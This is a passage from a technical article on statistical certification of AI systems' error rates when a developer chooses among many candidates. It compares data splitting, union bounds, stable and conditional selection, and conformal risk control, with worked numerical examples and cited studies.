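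Unlike the DKW inequality and the tests with binomial p-values, the band has only an asymptotic guarantee. Its failure probability approaches the stated level as the sample grows, but may exceed it at any given sample size. The approximation is worst when errors are rare. A candidate with no errors has no deviations, so its estimated standard error and upper bound are both zero, whether it was tested on 40 cases or 40,000. Syed and Yasaei saw the same problem with a different bootstrap, which resampled whole patient records, and used that bootstrap only as a sensitivity check. *Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon* switches to a finite-sample bound when a threshold selects fewer than 15 patients.

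Ordered tests alone do not avoid this problem, because their guarantees are only as exact as their p-values. The oncology method tests its thresholds in a fixed order, but many patients leave the study before their outcome is known, so it uses weighted estimates of the error rates with approximate bounds. Its guarantee is therefore also approximate.

### What an ordered test leaves unbounded

Only simultaneous bounds protect against every selection rule, and fixed-sequence testing provides them. It gives an upper bound of α on the error of each candidate that passed and a trivial bound of 1 for the rest. With probability at least 1 − δ, all these bounds hold together. The test gains its power by forgoing useful bounds for the candidates after the point where it stops.

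If the test stops at candidate s, the developer can also add the ordinary bound U_s, computed with the whole of δ, to the certificate without lowering its confidence level. Suppose the bound for j*, the first unsafe candidate, is true. The test then stops at j* or earlier. If it stops at j*, U_s is true by assumption. If it stops earlier, U_s is true because candidate s has a true error rate of at most α, and U_s is above α because s failed. In the five-threshold example without 0.99, the developer could add that the threshold of 0.60 has a selective error of at most 6.6%. If there had been a sixth threshold, the test would have given no bound for it.

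The ordered test shows only that the candidates that pass meet the limit. The threshold of 0.95 made one error in 150 cases, and dividing the allowed failure probability equally among the five thresholds bounds its selective error at 4.3%. The ordered test gives a bound of 5%, and would have given the same bound after 1,000 cases without an error. The developer therefore cannot use it to show how much better one certified candidate is than another, or how far the pick might be from the best on the list. *Informative Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Graphical Test Procedures* (2024) constructs intervals for graphical tests to estimate these differences.

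The developer also has to choose a risk limit in advance. Simultaneous bounds with equal shares hold for every limit at once, but in an ordered test the first unsafe candidate depends on the limit. Suppose candidate A has a true error rate of 6%, B has 11%, and the developer tests A before B. At a limit of 5%, the test makes an error if A passes. At 10%, A is safe, and the test makes an error if B passes. Each error can happen with probability up to δ, so a developer who runs the test at both limits and publishes whichever certificate looks better could be wrong with probability close to 2δ. To keep the total at δ, the developer would have to divide δ between the two limits.

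## The case for choosing on one sample and certifying on another

Simultaneous bounds and ordered tests both require the developer to list the candidates before seeing any calibration labels. Data splitting removes this requirement. The developer randomly divides the labelled cases into a selection sample and a certification sample, uses the selection sample to choose a candidate in any way they like, and fixes the choice. They then compute a single upper bound from the certification sample, using the whole of δ.

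### Why a single bound is enough

Call the selection sample D₁. Once D₁ is fixed, so is the pick. The certification sample is independent of D₁, so the pick's error count on it is binomial, and the proof for a single system fixed in advance gives

P(p_pick > U_pick | D₁) ≤ δ for every D₁.

Averaging over all possible selection samples gives P(p_pick > U_pick) ≤ δ.

For example, among the hundred systems with true error rates of 10%, the winner's ordinary bound is false 96% of the time. If the developer tests the winner alone on 200 fresh cases, the new bound is false 3.2% of the time, the same rate as for any system chosen in advance.

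K does not appear in the proof, so there can be infinitely many candidates, and nobody has to list them. The developer can read the errors in the selection sample, rewrite the prompt, retrain the model and invent a new rule for declining cases. A model trained from scratch on the selection sample needs no larger correction than a choice between two prompts. Unlike the Occam's razor bound, splitting requires no weights set in advance.

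Splitting also gives a stronger guarantee in one respect, because the probability that the bound fails is at most δ conditional on each possible pick, which simultaneous bounds do not ensure.

This doesn't contradict the theorem that only simultaneous bounds protect against every selection rule, because in that theorem the rule may use all the data. After splitting, the developer must choose before looking at the certification sample. If that sample shows that the chosen system handles long documents badly, they can't switch to the runner-up and keep the guarantee, as they could with simultaneous bounds.

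The two samples must also be independent. Zrnic and Jordan (*Post-Selection Inference via Algorithmic Stability*, 2022) note that this may be impossible when observations depend on one another in space or time. For example, a random split of hourly sensor readings puts neighbouring hours in different samples.

### The break-even number of candidates

Splitting uses fewer cases for the bound, while the union bound uses a smaller failure probability. Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple way to compare the two. If the developer spends a share s of the n cases on choosing, the margins added to the observed error rate are

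√( ln(1/δ) / (2(1 − s)n) ) with splitting, and √( ln(K/δ) / (2n) ) with a union bound over K candidates.

Splitting has the smaller margin when ln(1/δ)/(1 − s) is less than ln K + ln(1/δ). Rearranging gives

K > (1/δ)^(s/(1 − s)).

With half the cases spent on choosing and δ = 5%, the break-even point is K = 20. It depends heavily on s:

| Share spent on choosing | Break-even K at δ = 5% | Break-even K at δ = 1% |
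|---|---|---|
| 1/5 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| 1/3 | 4.5 | 10 |
| 1/2 | 20 | 100 |
| 2/3 | 400 | 10,000 |
| 4/5 | 160,000 | 100 million |

A smaller δ favours the union bound, because splitting multiplies ln(1/δ) by 1/(1 − s), while the union bound only adds ln K to it. According to Zrnic and Jordan, splitting widens intervals by a factor of about √(1/(1 − s)), whatever the selection rule. With an even split, the intervals are about 41% wider.

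The same break-even point holds for exact bounds when the chosen system makes no errors. At a 5% risk limit, a single bound needs 59 error-free cases. An even split needs twice that, 118 in total, while a union bound over 20 candidates needs 117.

When the chosen system makes some errors, splitting gives the tighter bound at a smaller number of candidates. Suppose there are 400 cases and the chosen system's observed error rate is 5% in both halves. The certification half gives a bound of 8.3%, while the union bound on all 400 cases gives 9.6% for 100 candidates. The break-even point is between 7 and 8 candidates. It is lower than the 20 given by Hoeffding's formula because that formula overstates the margin more at a failure probability of δ than at δ/K.

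### What the margins leave out

The comparison assumes that the pick has the same observed error rate either way, but a union bound uses the data that made the pick look good. If each of the hundred equally accurate systems is tested on its own 400 cases, the best makes about 26 errors, and its corrected bound is 11.5%. With an even split, the pick typically makes 20 errors on its 200 certification cases, which gives a bound of 14.2%. Both methods are valid, but the union bound gives the lower number even though K is far above the break-even point. The pick's luck offsets much of the extra margin. When one candidate is clearly better than the rest, its lead owes less to luck, and the margins are a better guide to which method gives the lower bound.

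A smaller selection sample also leads to worse choices. Suppose two systems have true error rates of 5% and 8%, and a developer tests each on its own sample and chooses the one with fewer errors. The developer will choose the worse system about 4% of the time with 400 cases per sample, and about 11% of the time with 200. The certificate is still valid, but it may be for the worse system.

The third omission is the risk of certifying nothing. With a 10% error limit, a chosen system with a true error rate of 5% passes a check on 200 cases about 80% of the time. If it fails, the developer has no certificate and no unused labels. Under a union bound over 100 candidates on all 400 cases, the same system would pass about 65% of the time, but other candidates could still pass. If three of the 100 had a true error rate of 5% and their errors were independent, at least one would pass about 96% of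 the time.

Splitting requires fewer runs, because the developer has to run only the chosen system on the certification sample. Testing 100 candidates on 400 cases takes 40,000 runs, compared with 20,200 after an even split. This matters for agents whose runs are slow or expensive.

### Certifying a shortlist

The developer can also use the selection sample to keep m finalists instead of one, then compute a bound for each on the certification sample with failure probability δ/m. The shortlist is fixed once the selection sample is fixed, so the union bound applies to the m finalists, and the original number of candidates doesn't enter the calculation.

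At a 5% limit, certifying a single pick takes 59 error-free cases in the certification sample. Certifying one of three finalists takes 80, and one of ten takes 104. Shortlisting all three equally good systems in the example raises the chance of at least one certificate from 80% to about 93%, again assuming independent errors. The developer can also use the selection sample to divide δ unequally among the finalists, or to order them for a fixed-sequence test, as Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues do.

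Priye and colleagues use a mixed design for systems that need a separate certificate for each group of cases, such as each tool that an agent can call. Small groups may have too few cases for any certificate, so the designer uses a set of planning labels to merge them into J larger units. The designer then tests each unit at δ/J on a fresh certification sample, going through its thresholds in a fixed order. The union bound has to cover only the J units, not the many groupings considered and discarded during planning.

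The planning labels are also split, with one half used to produce eight possible groupings and the other half to select one. The winner's curse cannot invalidate the certificate at this stage, but it can lead the planner to choose a grouping under which few units pass. In simulations with the same eight groupings, selecting on separate labels raised the share of traffic served under a certificate by an average of 4.8 percentage points, compared with reusing the labels that produced the groupings. The median gain was only 0.3 points, and the share fell in 11 of the 64 settings, so the benefit is concentrated in a minority of cases. Using planning labels to divide δ unequally among the units added 1.1 points on average.

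### Choosing a candidate that will pass

In *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning*, Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) choose a single rule on one sample and certify it on another. Their system translates a language model's answers to mathematics problems into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. It accepts an answer only if three measures of the formal evidence reach their cutoffs. Each cutoff has five possible values, so there are 125 rules.

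The procedure selects the rule that accepts the most of 76 development problems, among rules with an observed selective error of at most 15% on those problems. It then computes one Clopper–Pearson bound for that rule at δ = 5% from 151 other problems. If the bound is above 15%, the system accepts nothing. Choosing a new rule for each of several risk limits would break the guarantee.

At this limit, a single check needs 19 accepted answers with no errors, whereas a union bound over the grid needs 49. In the main experiment, only the single check certified a rule. Development uses a third of the 227 problems. Even if the union bound could use all 227, splitting would give the smaller margin with 5 or more candidates, and the grid has 125 rules.

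The weakness of their selection step is that it requires only that the observed error on the development problems be no higher than the limit. A rule with a true selective error of exactly 15% would meet this condition about half the time, but would pass the later check at most 5% of the time. Because the step favours rules that accept many problems, it tends to pick one close to the limit. If the observed error had to be below the limit by some margin, fewer problems would be accepted, but the single later check would be more likely to succeed.

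An earlier family of methods, called Seldonian algorithms, builds such a margin into the choice. The approach grew out of *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015), whose algorithm was designed to replace a decision-making policy only if the new one was unlikely to fall below a required level of performance. The algorithm uses a fifth of the data to find one candidate policy and the rest for a single safety test, which avoids a correction for the number of policies searched. If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found". Repeating the procedure k times can raise the total failure probability to kδ (Thomas, 2017, *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*).

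During the search, the algorithm uses the selection data to predict what bound each policy would get in the safety test. It then selects the policy with the best predicted performance among those predicted to pass. With little data, this search overfits and finds a policy that seems certain to pass but then fails. One version of the algorithm therefore searches only mixtures of the old policy and a new one, and uses cross-validation within the selection data to set how far to move from the old policy.

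Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, turned this into a general framework and named it after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user defines an undesirable behaviour and sets the maximum probability that the algorithm returns a system that exhibits it. One of their algorithms fits a linear formula for predicting students' grades, subject to a limit on the difference between the average prediction errors for men and women. There are infinitely many possible formulas, so a union bound over a finite list would not cover them.

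This algorithm also uses 20% of the data for choosing and 80% for the safety test. When it predicts the test's result, it uses a margin √2 times as large as the test's, to offset the optimistic bias introduced by the search. A poor prediction can cause the algorithm to return no solution, but it cannot invalidate the safety test.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) apply the method to language models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. They train a model to give helpful answers, subject to a deliberately pessimistic limit on harmfulness, and then test the finished model on separate prompts. In one experiment they used 72,000 samples for training and 4,000 for the safety test. The safety test evaluates only one candidate, even though training adjusts billions of parameters.

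Their guarantee has two limitations that splitting does not remove. The safety test uses Student's t-test, which treats the average harm score as normally distributed, so its failure probability is only approximate. They mention Hoeffding's inequality as an exact alternative when the scores are bounded. The scores also come from a second model trained on human judgements, so the certificate bounds that model's average score, and people might judge the same answers differently.

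Their experimental check of the failure probability is also weak. With δ = 10%, they ran the whole procedure 30 times and never obtained an unsafe model. Even if the runs had been independent, 30 runs without a failure would give a 95% upper bound of 9.5% on the failure rate, barely below the permitted 10%. The runs used resampled versions of the same data, so they provide even less evidence, and the case for the method rests mainly on the proof.

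## The case for promising less than protection against every choice

Data splitting avoids the union bound by withholding some cases from the choice. A developer who wants to use every case for both choosing and certifying can instead weaken the guarantee. The equivalence theorem shows that bounds that protect against every selection rule must all hold simultaneously, so any tighter bounds fail under some rule. The developer must therefore specify more about how they choose, or settle for a guarantee about averages.

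| Method | Guarantee | What the selection rule must be |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous bounds | P(p_k ≤ U_k for every k) ≥ 1 − δ | Anything, even a rule nobody wrote down |
| Correcting for plausible choices | P(p_pick ≤ U_pick) ≥ 1 − δ | One rule, declared in advance |
| Stable selection | P(p_pick ≤ U_pick) ≥ 1 − δ | Any rule with a known limit on how much it depends on the data |
| Conditioning on the choice | P(p_k ≤ U_k, given that the pick is k) ≥ 1 − δ for every k | One declared rule whose effect on the data the developer can calculate |
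| Guaranteeing the average | E(error rate of the deployed system) ≤ α | The method's own formula for setting a threshold |

### Correcting only for plausible choices

A union bound over a hundred prompts makes the developer pay for all of them, even if ninety did so badly that they could never have won. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *Locally Simultaneous Inference*, correct only for the candidates that could plausibly have been chosen. Suppose the declared rule is to deploy the candidate with the fewest errors on n cases. The developer sets aside a small part ν of the budget δ (a tenth of it in their experiments) and proceeds as follows:

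1. Compute w = √( ln(2K/ν) / (2n) ). By Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound, every observed error rate lies within w of its true rate, with probability at least 1 − ν.
2. Count the candidates whose observed error rate is within 4w of the lowest. Call this number m.
3. Give the winner a Clopper–Pearson bound with failure probability (δ − ν)/m.

The count m depends on the calibration labels, which would normally invalidate the division of the budget. The proof avoids this problem by using a fixed set G, which contains every candidate whose true error rate is within 2w of the best. If all the observed rates are within w of the true ones, the winner must belong to G, and every member of G has an observed rate within 4w of the lowest, so m is at least the size of G. The winner's bound is therefore at least as loose as the one a union bound over G would give. Since G does not depend on the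 data, that union bound fails with probability at most δ − ν. Adding the ν from the first step brings the total failure probability to at most δ.

If 100 candidates are tested on 2,000 cases, with δ = 5% and ν = 0.5%, and the winner makes 100 errors (an observed rate of 5%), the cutoff 4w is 20.6 percentage points.

| Results of the other 99 candidates | m | Failure probability for the winner's bound | Winner's bound |
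|---|---|---|---|
| All above 25.6% (clear winner) | 1 | 4.5% | 5.9% |
| One at 5.2%, the rest above 25.6% (near tie) | 2 | 2.25% | 6.1% |
| All below 25.6% | 100 | 0.045% | 6.8% |

An ordinary union bound gives 6.8% in every row, and a bound with no correction gives 5.9%. The 99 failures add almost nothing to the clear winner's bound, and a near tie with one rival adds only 0.2 percentage points.

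The weakness is that the cutoff is large. With 200 cases instead of 2,000, it is 65 points, so a rival to a winner with a 5% error rate drops out only if it gets more than 70% of cases wrong. Even with 10,000 cases, the cutoff is 9 points. Zrnic and Fithian point out that tighter inequalities than Hoeffding's would shrink it, and they use one in their own experiments. But the cutoff is still large in their simplest example, which has two normally distributed estimates and a total failure probability of 10%. The winner has to lead by 7.9 standard errors before the runner-up drops out. The margin then falls from 1.95 standard errors to 1.67, compared with 1.64 for no correction.

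For symmetric intervals, Zrnic and Fithian have a refined version that is never wider than the simultaneous intervals it starts from. The version in the table can be slightly wider, because it uses up ν of the error budget even when it removes no candidates. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) notes that splitting the budget also keeps the winner's interval from shrinking all the way to the uncorrected one, however far ahead the winner is.

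The developer has to declare the selection rule because the set of plausible choices depends on it. A developer who announces "fewest errors" and then deploys the cheaper of the two best candidates has no guarantee. The developer can keep more freedom by declaring a different rule, which fixes a cutoff in advance and shortlists every candidate with an observed error rate below it. The correction then covers all candidates with observed error rates up to 2w above the cutoff, and the bounds for all shortlisted candidates hold at once, so the developer can pick from the shortlist for any reason. Zrnic and Fithian acknowledge that ordinary simultaneous bounds are safer against a researcher who manipulates the data in ways the reader cannot see.

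### Selection rules that depend only weakly on the data

A choice made before seeing the data needs no correction, and a choice that depends on the data only slightly should need only a small one. Zrnic and Jordan make this precise with a definition from differential privacy. It compares the selection rule's pick with a random guess by someone who knows the population and the rule but has not seen the sample. The rule is ε-stable if there is a way of guessing such that, for almost every sample, no set of picks is more than e^ε times as likely under the rule as under the guess.

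The developer then computes the ordinary bound for the pick with failure probability δe^(−ε). The guess is independent of the data, so the bound for the guessed candidate is false with probability at most δe^(−ε). Replacing the guess with the real pick multiplies this probability by at most e^ε, whatever the value of K. The bound for the real pick is therefore false with probability at most δ, plus any small probability that the stability condition fails.

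Picking the candidate with the fewest errors is usually not very stable, because a few cases can change the winner. Zrnic and Jordan therefore add random noise to each candidate's score before choosing, and compute the bound from the original scores. More noise gives a smaller ε and a tighter bound, but also a worse choice.

For a hundred candidates, the required noise is large. If δ is 5% and half of it is reserved for failures of stability, the formula for normal estimates allows the selected candidate's bound a failure probability of 0.05% when the noise has an average size of 1.9 standard errors. With 200 cases and error rates near 10%, that is about 4 percentage points of noise. The union bound allows the same 0.05% for each of the hundred candidates, and it lets the developer deploy the one with the lowest measured error. Raising the allowance to 0.9% would take about 15 points of noise,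 which makes sense only if the best candidate is far ahead.

Stable selection compares better with the union bound on very long lists. With a million candidates, the same 1.9 standard errors of noise leave a share of 0.0065%, which the union bound would give on a list of about 770. Cho and colleagues use stable selection for this reason when choosing which customers to text, where the list of policies is long and the effects are small compared with the noise. They report that it found a policy meeting all the limits up to 300% more often than other methods with the same guarantee.

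Stability is also an alternative to data splitting, since both give up some quality of choice for a tighter bound. By Zrnic and Jordan's formula, ε = 1 gives intervals about as wide as those from splitting when 43% of the cases are used for choosing. In their simulations of choosing a variable for a regression, noisy selection on all the data made better choices than splitting at the same interval width. Noisy selection also works when the observations depend on one another and can't be split into independent halves.

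The developer needs to know only ε, and one correction covers every equally stable rule. But they must deploy whatever the noisy rule picks, because redrawing the noise until it picks a system they prefer would be a new selection rule with a different ε.

### Conditioning on the choice

Simultaneous bounds can be unreliable when a particular candidate is picked. Suppose version A has a true error rate of 5% and version B has 15%, and the developer tests each on 200 separate cases. B beats A in only about 3 samples in 10,000, but when it does, its test error is so far below 15% that its simultaneous bound is usually false, so customers who receive B usually get a false bound.

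A conditional guarantee holds separately within the draws that lead to each pick. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues argue in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) that someone assessing drug A because it won a trial needs a conditional guarantee. An unconditional one may be enough for someone who only asks about the winner, whichever drug that is. For the declared rule, the conditional guarantee implies the unconditional one, because averaging over the possible picks preserves the bound. Unlike the simultaneous guarantee, the conditional guarantee gives no protection if the developer chose by a different rule. Data splitting also gives a conditional guarantee.

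Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023), in *Inference on Winners*, construct conditional intervals from the whole sample. Their method assumes that the estimates are normally distributed with known standard errors. Let x be the winner's observed error rate, r the runner-up's and σ the winner's standard error, and suppose the candidates have independent samples. Before the selection, the winner's estimate could have fallen anywhere on the normal curve. Given that it won, it must have fallen below r, so the relevant distribution is the part of the curve below r. The upper bound U is the true rate at which an estimate as low as x would have probability δ under this truncated curve:

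Φ((x − U)/σ) / Φ((r − U)/σ) = δ,

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If the runner-up is far behind, the denominator is almost 1 and U is the ordinary uncorrected bound. The number of other candidates makes no difference.

### Why near ties make conditional bounds so wide

Suppose the winner's observed error rate is 5%, its standard error is 2 percentage points and δ = 5%. With two candidates, the bounds are:

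| Runner-up's observed error rate | Conditional bound | Hybrid bound | Union bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 8.9% |
| 9% | 8.9% | 8.9% | 8.9% |
| 7% | 11.4% | 10.2% | 8.9% |
| 5.5% | 29% | 10.6% | 8.9% |
| 5.1% | Above 100% | 10.6% | 8.9% |

When the lead, r − x, is small, the conditional bound is roughly x + σ² ln(1/δ)/(r − x), so halving the lead doubles the amount added to x. A system with a true error rate of 30% would rarely beat a runner-up at 5.5%, but when it did, it would usually win narrowly, so a narrow win is very little evidence against a true rate of 30%. Andrews and colleagues cite a proof that these conditional intervals have infinite expected length.

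*Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) describes the same problem in terms of hypothesis tests. If the developer picks the candidate with the smallest p-value, it passes the conditional test only when that p-value is less than δ times the next smallest. Suppose two independently tested prompts have p-values of 0.01% and 0.1%, and δ = 5%. Both easily pass the Bonferroni test, but the winner fails the conditional test because its p-value is a tenth of the other, and it needs to be less than a twentieth. The developer would have received the certificate if the second prompt had been sufficiently worse. According to the paper, the conditional test can beat the simultaneous one only when some p-values are conservative, which here means that some candidates have error rates well above the risk limit.

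Andrews and colleagues' hybrid method limits how loose the conditional bound can get. It first computes simultaneous bounds with a small failure probability β, which they set to δ/10. It then computes the conditional bound, further assuming that the winner's simultaneous bound is true, and uses failure probability (δ − β)/(1 − β) so that the total is δ. The result is never looser than the simultaneous bound at level β, which is 10.6% in the example. With a hundred candidates, that limit would rise to 12.8%, while the union bound would be 11.6% in every row. The hybrid would still give a clear winner a bound of about 8.3%.

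Hybrid intervals get the ceiling by giving up the conditional guarantee. *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) points out that they guarantee only P(p_pick ≤ U_pick) ≥ 1 − δ, the same as locally simultaneous inference. Andrews and colleagues still recommend the hybrid as the default unless someone specifically needs conditional validity.

Their two applications show how much the interval lengths depend on the size of the winner's lead. In a trial of job training for high-school dropouts at 13 American sites, one site in San Jose was far ahead of the rest. The conditional and hybrid intervals for its effect on earnings were within about 4% of the length of the uncorrected interval, while the simultaneous interval was over 47% longer. In the other application, they selected neighbourhoods in 50 urban areas by how much children who grew up there later earned, and many neighbourhoods had similar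 estimates. The average interval was 1.1 percentile points wide without correction, 3.6 with the hybrid method and 21.5 with the conditional one.

Randomising the choice can shorten conditional intervals while keeping them conditionally valid. Bakshi and colleagues pick each candidate with a probability that rises exponentially with its score. The loss of quality the developer will accept determines the amount of randomness. A narrow win no longer means that the winner's estimate was close to a hard boundary, because a slightly worse candidate could also have been picked. In one of their simulations, the standard conditional intervals were almost six times as long as those from randomised selection, which chose nearly as well as picking the top scores.

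These methods are harder to apply to certificates than to treatment effects. Error counts are often small, which makes the normal approximation poor in the cases a developer most wants to certify. Zrnic and Fithian tried the conditional and hybrid methods on simulated bounded data and found that the intervals could miss the true value far more often than promised, while both kinds of simultaneous interval remained valid. The developer must also calculate how the selection changes the distribution of the winner's estimate. This is straightforward when the rule is to pick the lowest error rate, but there is no such calculation when a team chooses by reading and discussing transcripts.

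### Guaranteeing the average

Conformal risk control drops the failure probability. It uses the calibration data to set a threshold so that the expected loss on a new case, averaged over both the calibration sample and the new case, is at most α. The loss must be monotone, meaning that a stricter threshold never increases the loss on any case.

One monotone loss counts a case as 1 if the system accepts it and gets it wrong, and as 0 otherwise. Its average is the joint error rate. If X(t) is the number of such errors among the n calibration cases at threshold t, the method uses the lowest threshold for which

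(X(t) + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

To see why this works, we pool the calibration cases with the new case and define t* as the lowest threshold at which at most a share α of the n + 1 pooled cases are accepted and wrong. The new case adds at most one error, so the threshold chosen from the calibration data also meets the pooled condition and cannot be lower than t*. Because the loss is monotone, the new case's loss at the chosen threshold is no larger than at t*. Because t* depends on all n + 1 cases in the same way, the new case's expected loss at t* equals the pooled average, which is at most α.

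With 200 cases and a limit of 5%, conformal risk control allows 9 accepted errors and needs no correction for the number of thresholds. A high-probability certificate at δ = 5% allows only 4 for a single threshold fixed in advance or for each step of an ordered test, and 2 for each of 20 thresholds under a union bound.

The buyer of one calibrated system has a threshold chosen from a single calibration sample and does not learn whether that system meets the limit. Suppose the threshold can take any value and no two scores are equal. With 200 cases, the true joint error rate at the chosen threshold averages 5.0% over calibration samples, but it exceeds 5% in about 45% of them and 7.7% in one in twenty. The average is more useful to a company that recalibrates every week on fresh labels, since good and bad weeks offset each other. Larger samples also help, and with 5,000 cases the rate exceeds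 5.5% in only one sample in twenty.

The formula sets the threshold, so the developer cannot choose it. If they calibrate five prompts this way and deploy the one that accepts the most cases, the proof no longer applies, because it covers only a single family of thresholds with a monotone loss.

### When the loss is not monotone

Selective error is not monotone, because raising a threshold can remove mostly correct answers and so increase the error rate among the rest. The step in the proof that compares the chosen threshold with t* then fails.

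Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, study a scoring rule that counts each accepted wrong answer as 1 − α, each accepted correct answer as −α, and each declined question as 0. The expected total is at most zero exactly when expected accepted errors divided by expected acceptances is at most α. An earlier method took the loosest threshold at which the calibration cases satisfied this inequality, with a small allowance. Wang and colleagues disprove that method's guarantee with an exact counterexample, in which there are 25 calibration cases, the limit is 20%, and the method's average selective error is 20.8%.

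One method starts from a safe threshold, called the anchor, and certifies it on a separate sample. It then uses a second sample to loosen the threshold by a limited number of cases. In one run with a limit of 20%, the anchor's certified expected total was at most −0.0806 per question. Each extra accepted answer can raise the total by at most 0.8. With 2,738 questions in the second sample, the search could extend over at most 275 further questions, since 2,739 × 0.0806 / 0.8 is just under 276.

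Wang and colleagues compared the less conservative version of this method with Learn then Test, which treats certification as a series of hypothesis tests. They used three question-answering datasets, four Qwen language models and five risk limits from 5% to 30%, for a total of 60 settings, and split the data randomly 100 times in each. Learn then Test used exact binomial tests with a union bound over 20 thresholds. The less conservative version retained more answers in 51 settings, the same number in three and fewer in six. In the three ties, neither method accepted any questions. In the six settings where Learn then Test retained more, both methods accepted over 99% of questions and differed by at most a quarter of a percentage point.

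Some of the gaps were large. With Qwen2.5-32B answering multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA under a 20% error limit, Learn then Test accepted 99.9% of questions with an observed selective error of 16.0%. The stability-compensated method accepted 77.5% with an error of 7.8%, leaving much of the permitted error unused. The number of labels does not explain the result, because the counts were the same when Learn then Test used only the second sample.

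The two guarantees concern different things:

- **Learn then Test:** with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data, the deployed threshold has a selective error of at most α.
- **The stability-compensated method:** with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample that certifies the anchor, the selective error averaged over possible second samples is at most α.

A buyer of one system would normally prefer the first guarantee, and in most of these settings the system with that guarantee also gave more answers. But neither guarantee implies the other. Learn then Test can deploy a bad threshold with probability up to δ, and these failures could push its average error above α. Wang and colleagues themselves say that Learn then Test may be preferable for a fixed deployment.

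The comparison is weaker evidence against average guarantees in general. The main experiments used the anchor with the largest certified margin, which tends to be a strict one. When Wang and colleagues used the loosest anchor that passed, their method accepted 99.97% of questions in the CommonsenseQA example, with an observed error of 16.0%. For monotone losses, the average guarantee permits more errors than a high-probability certificate (9 against 4 in the earlier example). The method lost answers in these experiments because the anchor was strict and because it made worst-case allowances for a loss that is not monotone.

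## How much the correction costs

People who prefer other methods mostly accept that simultaneous bounds are valid, but object that they are too loose. *Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon*, for example, calls a Bonferroni correction over a grid of thresholds "overly conservative". The correction grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so going from 1,000 to 10,000 candidates adds fairly little. Going from one candidate to a hundred adds more, and can more than double the number of labelled cases a developer needs. For a threshold that accepts few cases, the correction can make a certificate impossible.

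### The logarithmic penalty

For one candidate fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives the margin that the developer must add to the observed error rate:

ε₁ = √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

With K candidates, δ/K replaces δ:

ε_K = √( ln(K/δ) / (2n) ).

The margin for K candidates is √(1 + ln K / ln(1/δ)) times the margin for one. At δ = 5%, this ratio is 1.33 for 10 candidates, 1.59 for 100, 2.02 for 10,000, and 2.37 for a million. With 200 cases, going from one candidate to 100 widens the margin from 8.7 to 13.8 percentage points.

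To keep the margin the same, the developer needs 1 + ln K / ln(1/δ) times as many cases, or about 2.5 times for 100 candidates at 95% confidence. Certifying a single candidate at 99.95% confidence would take the same number of cases, since both require a bound with a failure probability of 0.05%.

Exact bounds are tighter than Hoeffding's, but the correction increases their margins by a larger factor than it increases Hoeffding's. In the earlier example of 10 errors in 200 cases, correcting for 100 candidates raises the Clopper–Pearson bound from 8.3% to 12.2%, which makes the margin above the observed 5% about 2.2 times as large. This corrected margin is still smaller than Hoeffding's margin for one candidate, so in this example a developer who switches from Hoeffding's formula to the exact calculation gets a tighter bound even after adding the correction.

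### How many more cases a certificate needs

The exact calculation, with δ/K in place of δ, gives the smallest sample with which the chosen candidate can pass. At a 5% limit and δ = 5%, the requirements are:

| Errors made by the chosen candidate | 1 candidate | 100 candidates | 1,000 candidates | 10,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 149 | 194 | 238 |
| 1 | 93 | 196 | 245 | 293 |
| 2 | 124 | 236 | 289 | 339 |
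| 5 | 208 | 342 | 402 | 459 |

In the first row, each tenfold increase in the number of candidates adds about 45 cases. The first hundredfold increase raises the requirement from 59 cases to 149, and the next raises it to 238.

The closer a candidate's observed error rate is to the limit, the more the correction multiplies the number of cases it needs. At an observed rate of 4%, a single candidate needs roughly 1,300 cases to pass a 5% limit, and a candidate on a list of 100 needs roughly 4,900, nearly four times as many. The ratio between the table's first two columns falls from 2.5 with no errors to 1.6 with five, but those columns compare candidates with the same number of errors, not the same error rate. Five errors in 342 cases is a rate of 1.5%, compared with 2.4% for five errors in 208, so a candidate has to perform better to pass with the correction.

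### A looser bound, a lower acceptance rate or no certificate

What the developer loses depends on where the risk limit falls. In the earlier example with 200 calibration cases and three thresholds, the correction raises the bound from 9.6% to 11.1% for the threshold of 0.80, and from 7.2% to 9.7% for the stricter threshold of 0.95. Compare a developer who happened to fix the best passing threshold in advance with one who chose from all three:

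| Risk limit | Fixed in advance | Chosen from three | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.80, answers 60% of cases | 0.80, answers 60% of cases | The stated bound is 1.5 points higher |
| 10% | 0.80, answers 60% of cases | 0.95, answers 20% of cases | The system declines 40% more of all cases |
| 9% | 0.95, answers 20% of cases | Nothing passes | There is no certificate |

At a limit of 12%, users get the same system with or without the correction. It changes only the number on the certificate, which a customer may not care about as long as it is below the limit.

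More data reduces the risk of ending up without a certificate. Suppose a candidate has a true error rate of 2%, the limit is 5% and δ is 5%:

| Calibration cases | Errors allowed, 1 candidate | Chance of passing | Errors allowed, 100 candidates | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 40% | Cannot pass | 0% |
| 200 | 4 | 63% | 1 | 9% |
| 500 | 16 | 97% | 10 | 58% |
| 1,000 | 38 | Over 99% | 28 | 97% |

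With 200 cases, a particular candidate is likely to be certified without the correction but unlikely to be certified with it. With 1,000 cases, the correction makes almost no difference to that candidate's chance of passing. If other candidates on the list are also good, the chance that at least one passes is higher.

### Why strict thresholds suffer most

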